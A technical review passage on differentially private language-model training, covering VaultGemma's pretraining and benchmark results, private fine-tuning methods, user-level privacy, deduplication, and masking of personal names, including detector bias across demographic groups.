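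The assumption about batch size isn't fully right either. When the team trained BERT-Tiny at a fixed noise-batch ratio of 2⁻¹⁵, the loss was 3.59 with a batch of 128 and 4.06 with a batch of 8,192, although they had expected larger batches to do at least as well as smaller ones. They ruled out several explanations, including a poorly chosen learning rate, and found the same pattern in a separate training pipeline. Most of the difference arose between batches of 128 and 512, so the error in extending results from a batch of 1,024 to much larger ones may be modest.

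A plan that minimizes the loss for a given ε may also provide less protection than another plan with the same ε. McKenna and colleagues fixed the budget at ε = 8 and δ = 10⁻⁸, varied the batch size, and found that some plans had almost the same predicted loss but differed substantially in how well an attacker could detect training records. They recommend that developers check this vulnerability as well as the loss when choosing a batch size.

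### How Google trained VaultGemma

VaultGemma, with about a billion parameters, was larger than any model in the BERT grid. Sinha and McKenna's team revised the method before using it. For each combination of model size and noise, they trained with seven learning rates and estimated the best rate from the results. They also trained separate models for each of five step counts, whereas the earlier study took readings partway through longer runs. VaultGemma's final loss was within 1% of their prediction. This is good evidence that developers can forecast the loss of an expensive private run, although a correct forecast for one plan doesn't prove that it was the best plan available.

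The main settings were:

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Privacy budget | ε ≤ 2, δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Privacy unit | one sequence of 1,024 tokens |
| Steps | 100,000 |
| Expected batch size | 517,989 sequences |
| Noise multiplier σ | 0.614 |
| Dataset | 13 trillion tokens, mainly English |
| Hardware | 2,048 TPU v6e chips |

Most of these choices follow from the need for large batches. The team kept sequences short to free up compute for more sequences per batch. Each chip processed four sequences at a time, 64 times per training step. Across all chips, this allowed up to 524,288 sequences per step, slightly more than the expected batch size.

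The extra room was useful because DP-SGD's random sampling produces batches of varying size. The team padded short batches and trimmed long ones, using a method whose privacy accounting allows for both. Their reported ε therefore applies to the sampling they actually used.

The team sampled some documents more than once, up to seven times, but counted each copy as a separate record when calculating the privacy guarantee. Someone whose page entered the dataset seven times therefore has less protection than ε = 2 suggests.

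The technical report doesn't give the total number of tokens processed, but the settings determine it:

$$100{,}000\times 517{,}989\times 1{,}024\approx 53\text{ trillion}.$$

This is about four passes through the dataset. Google's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) lists 2 trillion training tokens for Gemma 3 1B, an ordinary model of about the same size, so VaultGemma processed about 26 times as much text. The compute formula gives about 3.2 × 10²³ FLOPs for VaultGemma's training and 1.2 × 10²² for Gemma 3 1B's. The second figure excludes the compute used by a larger "teacher" model, whose predictions Gemma 3 learned to imitate.

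Even this batch was small relative to the dataset. Under the rule of N√(ε/T), returns for VaultGemma would start to diminish at a batch of roughly 57 million sequences, over a hundred times what the team used. Google could therefore have used more compute to train with a larger batch, which would have reduced the noise further at the same ε and with the same data. This might not have improved the model much, since its noise-batch ratio was already close to one in a million.

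No developer appears to have released a larger or newer privately pretrained language model than VaultGemma by December 2026. *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice* (Sinha, 2026), a June 2026 talk mainly about private fine-tuning, still used VaultGemma as the example of DP at production scale. Most of the evidence on how private pretraining affects a modern generative model therefore comes from the single VaultGemma training run.

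### VaultGemma's benchmark results

Sinha and McKenna's team compared VaultGemma with Gemma 3 1B and the largest version of GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters). Scores are percentages. The last column shows how much of Gemma 3's advantage over a simple guessing strategy VaultGemma retains.

| Benchmark | Task | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B | Guessing | Advantage retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
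| TriviaQA | Recall facts, with no options given | 11.24 | 39.75 | 6.00 | 0 | 28% |
| HellaSwag | Choose the likeliest continuation | 39.09 | 61.04 | 47.91 | 25 | 39% |
| ARC-E | Easier school science questions | 51.78 | 71.34 | 51.10 | 25 | 58% |
| ARC-C | Harder school science questions | 26.45 | 38.31 | 39.78 | 25 | 11% |
| PIQA | Everyday physical tasks | 68.00 | 77.37 | 70.51 | 50 | 66% |
| BoolQ | Yes-or-no questions about a passage | 62.04 | 68.75 | 61.80 | 62 | about 0% |
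| SIQA | Social situations | 46.16 | 49.28 | not given | 33 | 80% |

The largest drop is 28.5 points, on TriviaQA. This fits the theoretical prediction that private training makes rare facts harder to learn, since many trivia answers appear in relatively few documents. HellaSwag and ARC-E each drop by about 20 points. The losses on PIQA and SIQA are smaller, perhaps because common sense about objects and people recurs throughout the training text.

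A small drop in score can reflect a large loss of ability when the non-private model isn't much better than guessing. BoolQ falls by less than 7 points, but about 62% of its questions have the answer yes, so a program that always said yes would match VaultGemma's score. VaultGemma's ARC-C score is also close to chance. It may have lost most of its ability on these two tests, even though the drops are smaller than on TriviaQA.

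Small non-private models also score poorly on trivia. *T5Gemma 2* (2025), a report on a related family of models, includes scores for a non-private Gemma 3 with 270 million parameters: 39.4 on HellaSwag, 60.5 on BoolQ and 14.3 on TriviaQA. VaultGemma therefore performs about as well as a non-private model roughly a quarter of its size. It is 3 points worse on TriviaQA but nearly equal on HellaSwag, which may be a weak sign of an extra loss of factual knowledge. However, the same report gives Gemma 3 1B a BoolQ score of 66.1, almost 3 points below the figure in the table, so small differences between reports are weak evidence.

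### Are private models five years behind?

Sinha and McKenna's team conclude that private training now produces models about as useful as non-private ones from roughly five years earlier. They base this on the comparison with GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019.

The scores only partly support the claim. VaultGemma beats GPT-2 by 5 points on TriviaQA, which tests recall of facts, and the two are nearly level on ARC-E and BoolQ. GPT-2 is almost 9 points ahead on HellaSwag, which tests predicting how a passage continues, and 2.5 points ahead on PIQA. It also leads by 13 points on ARC-C, but that figure is suspicious because it puts GPT-2 above Gemma 3 on the harder science questions, while GPT-2 is 20 points behind Gemma 3 on the easier ones.

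It is also unclear how many worked examples VaultGemma's prompt included in the HellaSwag test. The technical report gives the number as zero, while the model card, Google's *vaultgemma 1b*, gives it as ten. Both report the same score.

"Five years behind" is therefore a fair rough description of the scores, but it understates how much performance was lost to private training. VaultGemma had a more recent architecture than GPT-2 and used the 13-trillion-token dataset Google assembled for its 2024 Gemma 2 models. A model trained on that dataset without differential privacy would almost certainly have beaten GPT-2 easily. The comparison shows how useful a private model can be today, but gives little indication of how much better VaultGemma would have been without the noise.

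In return for these losses, VaultGemma has a formal privacy guarantee, and its team detected no memorization. However, Diwan, Wang and Alabi argue in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model* that the team's test probably missed the sequences most likely to leak.

### The missing baseline

Gemma 3 1B is the usual non-private comparison for VaultGemma, but the two differ in much more than privacy. Gemma 3 was trained on a newer data mixture with more languages, has a different arrangement of attention layers, and was trained with a teacher model. VaultGemma had no teacher, so the comparison probably overstates the capability lost to privacy. The difference in training length probably makes that loss look smaller, because Gemma 3 processed only 2 trillion tokens to VaultGemma's 53 trillion and would probably have scored higher with as many. Nobody knows which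 of these effects is larger.

Gemma 2 2B shares VaultGemma's data mixture but has about twice as many parameters. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) compare VaultGemma with Gemma 2 2B and the other comparison model in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, their study of false statements. If VaultGemma does worse than both, differences in data alone or size alone can't easily explain the result. But the difference in scores still doesn't isolate the effect of privacy-preserving training, because neither model shares VaultGemma's full training recipe.

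A proper baseline would use VaultGemma's architecture, data, batch size and number of steps, but without clipping or noise. It would take about as much compute as VaultGemma, according to the compute formula. A second baseline, with settings that suit non-private training, would show whether the large batches and short sequences also reduce performance. No such models are public. The BERT grid is closer to a controlled experiment because it includes runs without noise that use the same data, models and batch size. But those runs still clip the gradients, and they measure only how well a model fills in hidden tokens.

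A developer with a fixed amount of compute needs a comparison that accounts for training compute. Gemma 3 4B has about 3.9 billion parameters in its language model and was trained on 4 trillion tokens. By the compute formula, its training took less than a third of the FLOPs that VaultGemma's did, again without counting the teacher. *T5Gemma 2* reports that Gemma 3 4B scores 74.9 on HellaSwag, 79.1 on BoolQ and 65.7 on TriviaQA. Its TriviaQA score is almost six times VaultGemma's.

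## Fine-tuning experiments with differential privacy

Most developers who want differential privacy start with a model pretrained on public text without privacy, and use DP-SGD only when they fine-tune it on sensitive text. The guarantee then covers the fine-tuning data, such as hospital notes or customer emails, but not the web pages used for pretraining. This compromise makes the private stage much easier, because the model has already learned grammar and common facts and only has to learn a task or a style from the sensitive data.

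Two early papers established the approach. In *Differentially Private Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2021), Da Yu and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-Large at ε = 6.7. It reached 87.8% accuracy on MNLI, which tests whether a model can judge if one sentence follows from another, compared with 90.2% without privacy. They also trained GPT-2 to turn structured data into sentences at ε = 6.8. Its BLEU score, which measures overlap with human-written answers, rose from 38.5 for the smallest version to 43.8 for the largest, against a non-private baseline of 48.1. Li, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) reported similarly encouraging results in *Large Language Models Can Be Strong Differentially Private Learners* and introduced ghost clipping, which calculates the length of each example's gradient without storing the gradient, which saves a great deal of memory.

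MNLI has only three possible answers, so a model needs to learn little from any one example. Predicting every word of a private email is harder. More recent experiments usually measure how well a model predicts text by its perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. A model with a perplexity of 20 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

### Adapters under noise

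Full fine-tuning changes every parameter of the model. Adapters leave the pretrained parameters unchanged and train a small set of additional ones. The most common adapter, LoRA, adds the product of two thin matrices to an existing weight matrix. One of GPT-2's attention matrices has 768 × 2,304 entries, or about 1.8 million. The smallest LoRA adapter in the experiments below trains 6,144 parameters to modify this matrix. A tensor-train adapter represents the change as a longer chain of small blocks and needs 324 parameters for the same matrix.

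With other settings equal, the length of the noise vector grows with the square root of the number of trainable parameters, so training fewer parameters adds less noise. *Privacy Enhanced PEFT* (Kunwar and Gupta, 2026) compared full fine-tuning of GPT-2's 124 million parameters with training LoRA adapters, which averaged about 498,000 parameters, and tensor-train adapters, which averaged about 66,000. By this rule, the noise vector is about 16 times shorter for LoRA than for full fine-tuning, and about 43 times shorter for tensor-train.

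The table gives their perplexities on the Enron emails and on Penn Treebank, a set of *Wall Street Journal* articles. The adapter figures are averages over eight adapter sizes.

| Data | Method | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 | ε = 5 | No privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enron | Full fine-tuning | 28.81 | 27.05 | 24.92 | 14.31 |
| Enron | LoRA | 29.29 | 27.62 | 26.44 | 18.79 |
| Enron | Tensor-train | 27.52 | 26.55 | 24.99 | 20.14 |
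| Penn Treebank | Full fine-tuning | 56.18 | 53.38 | 47.79 | 19.75 |
| Penn Treebank | LoRA | 60.41 | 58.59 | 53.81 | 28.86 |
| Penn Treebank | Tensor-train | 58.47 | 55.39 | 48.71 | 31.45 |

Tensor-train adapters do better than LoRA at every privacy budget, as expected from the noise argument. But full fine-tuning also does better than LoRA at every budget, despite having by far the most noise, and on Penn Treebank it is the best private method. This fits the theory that noise does little harm in directions that hardly affect the loss. The harm depends on how much noise falls on parameters that the output is sensitive to, and the number of parameters is a poor measure of that.

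The table also shows that the choice of baseline can hide how much DP worsens performance. On Enron at ε = 5, privacy raises perplexity by 24% for tensor-train adapters and 74% for full fine-tuning, but both end at about 25. The increase is smaller for tensor-train adapters because they do worse without privacy. A developer deciding whether to use DP at all should compare 25 with 14.3, the best non-private result.

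Better training settings might improve these results. Kunwar and Gupta used batches of only 32 examples, and private training usually works best with much larger ones. The learning rate for tensor-train adapters was 50 times that for full fine-tuning, so some of the difference between the methods may come from the learning rates.

Another way to limit the damage is to train only some of the model's layers. Sha, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *DP-SelFT* that noisy updates can disrupt useful structure from pretraining, so the best layers to train are those that can both learn the task and tolerate noise. Their method generates artificial examples from the sensitive data under DP. It then briefly fine-tunes different sets of layers on these examples, applying the most harmful perturbation of the same size as the expected noise, and keeps the set that performs best. Because the artificial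 examples are already private, the search uses no further privacy budget. At ε = 5, the method raised the average accuracy of OPT-350M, a small open model, from 64.99% to 67.34% on four language-understanding datasets. Sha and colleagues still describe the gap between private and non-private fine-tuning as substantial, even with LoRA.

### Why prefix-tuning fails

Prefix-tuning trains a set of vectors at each layer that act like extra tokens before the prompt. In *Can Differentially Private Fine-tuning LLMs Protect Against Privacy Attacks?*, Du, Liu and Cao (2025) compared it with full fine-tuning, LoRA and P-tuning, which learns vectors for the input only. They found that prefix-tuning performed about as well as full fine-tuning without DP, but was by far the worst of the four methods with DP. Under DP, the other three methods did better on GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) than on the smallest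 GPT-2, while prefix-tuning did worse.

Du and colleagues suggest that full fine-tuning and LoRA spread the noise over more parameters, while prefix-tuning concentrates it on a few that strongly influence the output. That strong influence is a plausible reason why prefix-tuning handles noise worse, but the number of parameters can't be the reason. Their 30-position prefix has about 550,000 trainable parameters in the smallest GPT-2, over eight times as many as the average tensor-train adapter, which performed well despite the noise.

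The starting point may matter more. LoRA normally begins with one of its two matrices set to zero, so the model's behavior is unchanged at first, whereas a new prefix disrupts it immediately. *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models* (Marek, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) reports that adding an untrained prefix to Pythia 1B raised its loss on Enron emails from 2.388 to 3.062. Private training at ε = 8 brought the loss down to 2.426. At ε = 0.1, the loss fell only to 3.002 with the prefix, compared with 2.403 for LoRA.

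This doesn't explain every result. On German Wikipedia the untrained prefix raised the loss even more, from 2.732 to 5.348, but training at ε = 0.1 brought it down to 2.838. On another model, GPT-Neo 1.3B, prefix-tuning failed completely at ε = 8. Its losses on all six datasets were between 11.2 and 12.5, worse than the loss of about 10.8 that would result from giving every token the same probability.

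### Familiar and unfamiliar data

Marek and colleagues chose their datasets to vary in how closely they resembled the model's pretraining text. Pythia learned from the Pile, a large public collection that includes books, computer code and the Enron emails. SAMSum, a set of chat conversations with summaries, and German Wikipedia lie outside it. The table shows the loss of Pythia 1B on unseen examples after full fine-tuning:

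| Fine-tuning data | In the Pile's sources? | Before fine-tuning | No privacy | ε = 8 | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAMSum | no | 2.747 | 2.251 | 2.457 | 2.759 |
| German Wikipedia | no | 2.732 | 2.511 | 2.726 | 2.747 |
| Books | yes | 3.011 | 2.934 | 2.999 | 3.028 |
| Enron emails | yes | 2.388 | 2.375 | 2.397 | 2.413 |
| GitHub code | yes | 1.539 | 1.598 | 1.566 | 1.577 |

Private fine-tuning at ε = 8 kept 58% of the improvement from non-private fine-tuning on SAMSum, but about 3% on German Wikipedia. On Enron, the gap between private and non-private models was very small, but only because even non-private fine-tuning barely improved the model. At ε = 0.1, the model was slightly worse on all five datasets than before fine-tuning.

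Marek and colleagues were mainly studying leakage, so they chose settings that gave the different methods similar losses. Their figures therefore don't show the best that private fine-tuning can do, and they are little help in judging which method performs best.

Small changes in loss can also correspond to large changes in the text a model writes. ROUGE-1 measures how many words in that text match a reference text. On SAMSum, full fine-tuning scored 44.3 without privacy, 38.8 at ε = 8 and 21.5 at ε = 0.1, while LoRA scored 44.0, 38.4 and 17.9.

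The benchmark also tested whether private fine-tuning worsens a model's performance outside the domain of the fine-tuning data. After private LoRA training on SAMSum at ε = 8, the loss on each of the other datasets rose by at most 0.008. Full fine-tuning had equally little effect. Prefix-tuning on SAMSum raised the loss more, by 0.55 on German Wikipedia and 0.26 on Enron.

The LoRA result is reassuring for SAMSum, where the model had clearly learned something. Elsewhere it is less informative, because private training had barely changed the model and so was unlikely to cause much forgetting. Marek and colleagues compared the private models only with the original Pythia, not with non-privately fine-tuned models, so their results can't show whether privacy increased or reduced forgetting.

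### Private training as regularization

A small clinical study does include that comparison, and its private models came out ahead. Mivule (2026), in *LLM-CEG*, fine-tuned DistilGPT-2, a model with 82 million parameters, on 300 artificial patient records. Each record was a short sentence built from fields such as a name, an age, a diagnosis and a medication. After ten passes through the data, Mivule tested the models on 50 general sentences with no clinical content:

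| Training | Final training loss | Perplexity on general sentences |
|---|---|---|
| No privacy | 0.15 | 179.91 |
| ε = 8 | 1.04 | 119.63 |
| ε = 2 | 2.79 | 121.27 |
| ε = 0.5 | 6.08 | 121.97 |

Mivule attributes the difference to overfitting. In this explanation, the non-private model fitted the repetitive records so closely that it lost some of its general ability. Clipping and noise prevented this in the private models, an effect called regularization. The GitHub results of Marek and colleagues show a milder version of the same pattern, where non-private fine-tuning raised the loss from 1.539 to 1.598 and private fine-tuning at ε = 8 raised it only to 1.566.

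The explanation is plausible, but the private models may have kept their general ability because they learned very little. At ε = 0.5, Mivule used a noise multiplier of 3.9 with batches of eight records. That gives a noise-batch ratio of about 0.5, compared with roughly one in a million for VaultGemma. The final training loss was still 6.08, so this model had hardly learned the records. The study doesn't report DistilGPT-2's perplexity before fine-tuning. If it was also about 120, private training left the model's general ability roughly unchanged, but if it was much lower, private training did damage too.

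The non-private model probably remained much better at modelling patient records, the task it was trained for. Mivule reports how much higher each model's loss was on unseen records than on training records. Adding this difference to the final training loss gives a loss on unseen records of roughly 0.45 without privacy, 1.07 at ε = 8 and 6.1 at ε = 0.5.

Other ways to prevent overfitting take less compute. The non-private run's training loss averaged 1.00 in its first pass, slightly below the ε = 8 model's final loss after ten passes. Stopping the non-private run after that first pass might have preserved its general ability just as well, but Mivule didn't test this.

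Fifty sentences are too few for a firm conclusion, especially with one training run per setting. If the reported figure is an average of each sentence's perplexity, a single sentence whose perplexity rose by 3,000 would account for the entire difference between 120 and 180. The differences among the three private models are far too small to rank them. The study is reasonable evidence that ten passes over 300 near-identical sentences can harm a model and that DP-SGD limits the harm, but it doesn't show that privacy improves a well-run fine-tuning job.

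### Protecting people instead of examples

All the fine-tuning results so far come from training that protects single examples, but one person may have written many of them. *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Chua, Huang and colleagues, 2024) uses its own version of the Enron data, in which the median sender wrote two emails and the most prolific wrote 5,049. A guarantee for each email would leave the most prolific sender with almost no formal protection.

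Chua and colleagues compared two ways to protect everything a sender wrote. Group privacy keeps at most k emails from each sender and adds enough noise to hide all k together. User-wise DP-SGD changes the algorithm to draw a batch of senders, average the gradients of several emails from each one, clip each average, and add noise to the sum of the clipped averages. No sender can shift the sum by more than the clipping threshold, however many emails they wrote.

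They fine-tuned the smallest GPT-2 with LoRA. User-wise DP-SGD was slightly better in most cases, and gave these perplexities:

| Data | Privacy unit | ε = 1 | ε = 3 | ε = 8 | No noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enron emails | sender | 33.36 | 30.98 | 28.32 | 18.64 |
| BookSum summaries | book | 27.29 | 27.15 | 27.02 | 24.12 |

Chua and colleagues didn't run the same experiment with a guarantee for each email, so it's uncertain how much more perplexity rises when each sender is protected instead. Kunwar and Gupta's results allow a comparison, since they also fine-tuned GPT-2 on Enron with LoRA and reached almost the same perplexity without privacy, 18.79. At ε = 1, their models had a perplexity of 27.6 with each example protected, while Chua and colleagues' had 33.4 with each sender protected. The difference of about six points is only a rough estimate, because the two teams prepared the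 data and trained the models differently. Kunwar and Gupta's small batches probably make it smaller than it would be in a fair test.

Part of the performance loss comes from training on less of each person's writing. In the group-privacy experiments, cutting the limit from ten emails per sender to two raised perplexity from 19.53 to 23.00 before any noise was added. With noise, the best limit depends on the privacy budget, ε. At ε = 1, five emails per sender gave a better result than ten because each additional email requires more noise, but at ε = 8, ten was best.

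Protecting whole users can also cause a major drop in performance when there are few of them, according to *User Inference Attacks on Large Language Models*, a 2023 paper on detecting whether a person's writing was in the training data. Studies of such guarantees commonly use datasets with around 100,000 users, according to the same paper. The Enron data has about 18,000 senders.

BookSum has fewer than 200 books, yet its gap is much smaller, probably because GPT-2 had less to learn from it. Before fine-tuning, GPT-2's average perplexity on randomly selected records was about 34 for BookSum and 215 for Enron.

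Chua and colleagues also examined a more advanced algorithm, by Asi and Liu, that is optimal in theory when everyone's data come from the same distribution. It can add less noise when different people's gradients are similar. It offered no advantage on these datasets because the gradients were about a full clipping length apart, and they would have to be within about a tenth of that length for the algorithm to help.

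### Is the pretraining text really public?

Florian Tramèr and colleagues (2024) object to the way researchers describe models that combine public pretraining with private fine-tuning. Text on the open web can still be sensitive, for example when someone has posted another person's details without permission, and the privacy guarantee covers only the fine-tuning data. They also argue that the usual test tasks resemble the pretraining data too closely. A model that has already learned most of a task from public data needs little from the private examples, so these tests will understate how much private training reduces performance.

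The results of Marek and colleagues support the second point. After full fine-tuning at ε = 8, the loss was at most 0.07 higher than without privacy on the three kinds of text from the Pile, and about 0.21 higher on SAMSum and German Wikipedia. Hospital notes and internal company records are probably less like web text than most benchmarks, so the increase in loss on them is likely to be closer to 0.21. Marek and colleagues also found that, at the same ε, attackers could more easily detect fine-tuning data that resembled the pretraining text.

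Developers can't always check for overlap. Marek and colleagues left out Gemma 2 and Llama because Google and Meta haven't disclosed the models' training data.

If a hospital privately fine-tunes a model on patient notes that were never on the web, the full stated guarantee applies to those patients. It doesn't protect people whose personal details were in the pretraining data. If a document appears in both datasets, private fine-tuning protects only the copy in the fine-tuning data.

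Developers can answer the objection about sensitive web text more fully by starting from a model like VaultGemma, whose pretraining was also private. This gives people who appear in the web text some protection too, although the guarantee covers only individual sequences of 1,024 tokens. But the fine-tuned model also inherits the weaknesses of private pretraining, including VaultGemma's poor recall of facts, which fine-tuning on a few thousand private records is unlikely to fix.

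## Experiments that remove or replace personal data

Developers who don't want to pretrain with DP can instead use less personal data in pretraining. In their survey *SoK*, Staab, Jovanović and colleagues (2025) describe data minimization, a principle in privacy laws such as the EU's GDPR, as collecting only the data strictly necessary for a task. The effect on a language model depends heavily on how developers reduce the data, and some methods can even improve the model.

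### Removing duplicates

Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, found one 61-word sentence repeated 61,036 times in C4, a widely used collection of web text. They built two tools to remove duplicates. One finds runs of at least 50 tokens that occur in more than one document and deletes the repeats. The other finds nearly identical documents and keeps one from each group. On C4, the first tool removed about 7% of the tokens and the second removed about 3% of the documents.

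They then trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on the original C4 and on each cleaned version. Training on cleaned data did not make the models worse at predicting text from other sources, and in some cases it lowered perplexity by up to 10%. The models trained on cleaned data did worse on test passages with copies in the original training data, which gave the model trained on that data an unfair advantage. This may explain why *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) reports a higher test loss after deduplication, since its test text came from ordinary C4, which includes duplicates.

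Repeating training documents wastes compute. In *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained small models on text in which repeated documents made up 10% of the tokens, and varied how often each one appeared. Repeating a medium-sized set of documents a moderate number of times did the most damage. For a model with 344 million parameters, the worst case was around 155 repeats, which raised its loss to that of a model trained without repetition using only 67% of the compute.

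Deduplication improves privacy because memorization rises steeply with repetition. Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022), in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, found that models produced a passage with ten copies in the training data about 1,000 times as often as a passage with one. But deduplication leaves one copy of everything, so a phone number that appears once stays in the data.

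Repetition can also help a model learn facts. Lee and colleagues warned that deduplication might hurt tasks that require memorization, such as answering questions without a reference text, but didn't test this. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested it in *Scalable Frequency- and Length-Aware Subdocument Deduplication for Large Language Model Pretraining* by training 30-billion-parameter models on differently cleaned versions of FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. Natural Questions and TriviaQA test factual knowledge, and GSM8K contains school maths problems. The last column averages these three with five other benchmarks.

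| Training data | Tokens available | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | GSM8K | Average of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further deduplication | 6.28 trillion | 25.87 | 78.75 | 32.17 | 51.89 |
| Near-identical documents removed | 1.01 trillion | 27.65 | 77.92 | 29.74 | 51.51 |
| Also one copy kept of each repeated passage | 0.80 trillion | 24.32 | 77.36 | 34.42 | 52.14 |
| Also more copies kept of short or less common passages | 0.91 trillion | 28.14 | 78.89 | 33.51 | 52.90 |

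Keeping a single copy of every repeated passage gave the lowest scores on both factual tests, although the overall average rose slightly. Wang and colleagues' method, in the last row, kept more copies of passages that recur only a few times and avoided the factual loss. Passages repeated many times were mostly menus, copyright notices and advertisements, which can be removed without harming the model. On web pages that contain code, the same method raised the average score on five benchmarks from 37.98 to 41.40.

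These differences are small, and the experiment favours deduplication in one respect. Every model read about 295 billion tokens, and even the smallest dataset had more text than that. A developer who is short of data might lose more by deleting most of it.

The gains from deduplication also vary by language. *FineWeb2* (2025), which describes a multilingual web dataset, compared models trained on 350 billion tokens per language before and after deduplication. Performance improved in most languages, but some showed little or no gain, and the size of the gain didn't depend on how much text the language had. Larger models may need a broader definition of a duplicate. According to *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (2026), documents with the same meaning but different wording increasingly act as copies as models become more capable.

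### Masking names and places

Masking keeps a document but replaces the identifying details in it. An invented line from a clinic's notes shows what goes missing:

| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Original | Maria Keller flew home to Basel from Lagos on 3 March and developed malaria. Mrs Keller's sister, Anna Weiss, has the same fever. |
| Numbered placeholders | PERSON1 flew home to PLACE1 from PLACE2 on 3 March and developed malaria. Mrs PERSON2's sister, PERSON3, has the same fever. |
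| Plain deletion | [removed] flew home to [removed] from [removed] on [removed] and developed malaria. Mrs [removed]'s sister, [removed], has the same fever. |

The placeholders preserve the journey, the illness and the family tie. But the model can no longer learn that travellers from Lagos sometimes return with malaria, which would be useful for the next patient. It also loses the connection between Maria Keller and Mrs Keller, because simple masking software gives each form of a name its own number. If the numbering restarts in every document, the model can't link this note to the patient's notes from last year. Plain deletion also removes the date and the distinction between people and places.

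Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledgeless Language Models*, provide the clearest measurement of this loss. They pretrained pairs of models with the same architecture, amount of data and training settings. One of each pair read the original text, and the other read text in which software had replaced names with numbered placeholders. They left dates and numbers alone. Their aim was to make models rely on supplied documents more than on memory, but the method is the same as masking for privacy. These are the results for models with 1.7 billion parameters, trained on 20 billion tokens:

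| Test | Original text | Masked text |
|---|---|---|
| LAMA, facts from memory | 33.8% | 3.7% |
| SQuAD, questions answered from memory | 27.5% | 1.9% |
| SQuAD, with the relevant passage supplied | 49.8% | 56.7% |
| Natural Questions, with the relevant passage supplied | 25.9% | 30.6% |
| PIQA, everyday physical tasks | 75.0% | 80.7% |

The masked model could recall almost no facts about named people and places, but did better when given a passage to read. Both results partly reflect how Cohen and colleagues ran the tests. They masked the questions too, and a model can't recall where PERSON1 was born without knowing who PERSON1 is. When a passage is supplied, masking may make the task easier by narrowing the likely answers to a few placeholders. They also fine-tuned every model on each benchmark, so the scores don't show how the models would do straight after pretraining.

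The improvement on PIQA is harder to dismiss because its questions concern objects and seldom name anyone, and the masked model scored higher in all seven pairs that Cohen and colleagues trained. Masking random tokens didn't have the same effect in their tests. A small model may benefit from not having to predict names. If so, a larger model with enough capacity to learn both names and common sense might gain nothing.

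Nobody appears to have published a matched comparison like this for a large modern model. Cohen and colleagues' biggest model had 3 billion parameters and was trained on only 2.5 billion tokens. *On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models* (2026) tests bigger models, including one with 72 billion parameters, but masks personal data only in their prompts. The effect varied widely across 11 benchmarks, and some scores improved. These results indicate how much each task depends on names at inference, but not how masking the training data would affect performance, because all the models were trained on unmasked text.

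Hospitals often mask personal details in notes before training, but Landes, Chaise and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Clinical Models with Pseudo Data for De-identification*, observe that researchers have done little to understand how this affects the model. The evidence on sensitive text comes mostly from small models and narrow tasks. *End-to-end pseudonymization of fine-tuned clinical BERT models* describes an earlier study that used eight general language tasks. Masking harmed performance only slightly in that study, and replacing real names with realistic false ones worked better than the other methods.

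The same review gives an example of a larger loss. One team used health records with false names to train software that finds identifying details, then ran it on real records. Its F1 score, which combines the share of details it finds with the share of its detections that are correct, was 0.728, compared with 0.862 for software trained on real records. The false names were apparently not similar enough to the real ones for this task, which depends on recognizing names.

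*Analyzing Leakage of Personally Identifiable Information in Language Models* (2023) compares masking with DP for fine-tuning and concludes that DP greatly reduces the leakage of personal details but can't eliminate it, so masking is still necessary. It recommends masking less aggressively when DP provides some protection, to keep more useful text.

### Whose names the software misses

Masking depends on software that recognizes personal information, and its errors don't fall evenly. *Behind the Mask* (2022) tests name detectors from Amazon, Google and Microsoft on several sets of names. The table gives the average percentage of names that each detector missed in the New York City set:

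| Detector | White | Black | Hispanic | Asian or Pacific Islander |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 26.9 | 28.9 | 20.1 | 21.3 |
| Google | 29.2 | 56.3 | 34.2 | 43.6 |
| Microsoft | 25.9 | 32.6 | 21.2 | 22.0 |

Google's detector missed Black names almost twice as often as White names. In another set, it missed 51.2% of Asian and Pacific Islander names and 18.6% of White names. But the pattern depends on the detector. In the New York set, Amazon's and Microsoft's detectors missed fewer Hispanic and Asian names than White names.

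Newer detectors can do much better on text they were built for. *Harnessing Moderate-Sized Language Models for Reliable Patient Data Deidentification* reports that a version of Mistral 7B had a recall of 99.2% for names in emergency department notes, counted by note. For all identifying details together, recall was 93.3%. These overall figures don't measure whether the remaining errors affect some groups more than others.

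If the detector misses a name, that person's details stay in the training data, while masking a name removes useful knowledge along with the private details. Groups whose names are often missed therefore get less privacy, and groups whose names are usually caught may be less well represented in what the model knows. Cohen and colleagues checked 50 documents by hand and estimated that their software caught about 87% of names. They think the names it missed were more likely to be rare. If so, masking removed much of what the model could have learned about presidents and capital cities, but was less reliable for the obscure people who most need protection.

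Detectors can also remove too much, for example by treating the "Parkinson" in Parkinson's disease as a patient's name. *Benchmarking transformer-based models for medical record de-identification* compares nine systems on 3,650 records from a UK hospital group and finds that smaller language models often removed too much or invented text. *Behind the Mask* measures only missed names, so it doesn't show whether detectors also remove more harmless text for some groups than for others. No controlled study appears to have measured how detector errors in different languages affect a large pretrained model.

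Deleting personal data would not be simple even if detection were perfect. Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025) found in *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* that removing one person's details from the training data and retraining the model can make another person's details extractable.

### Dropping whole sources

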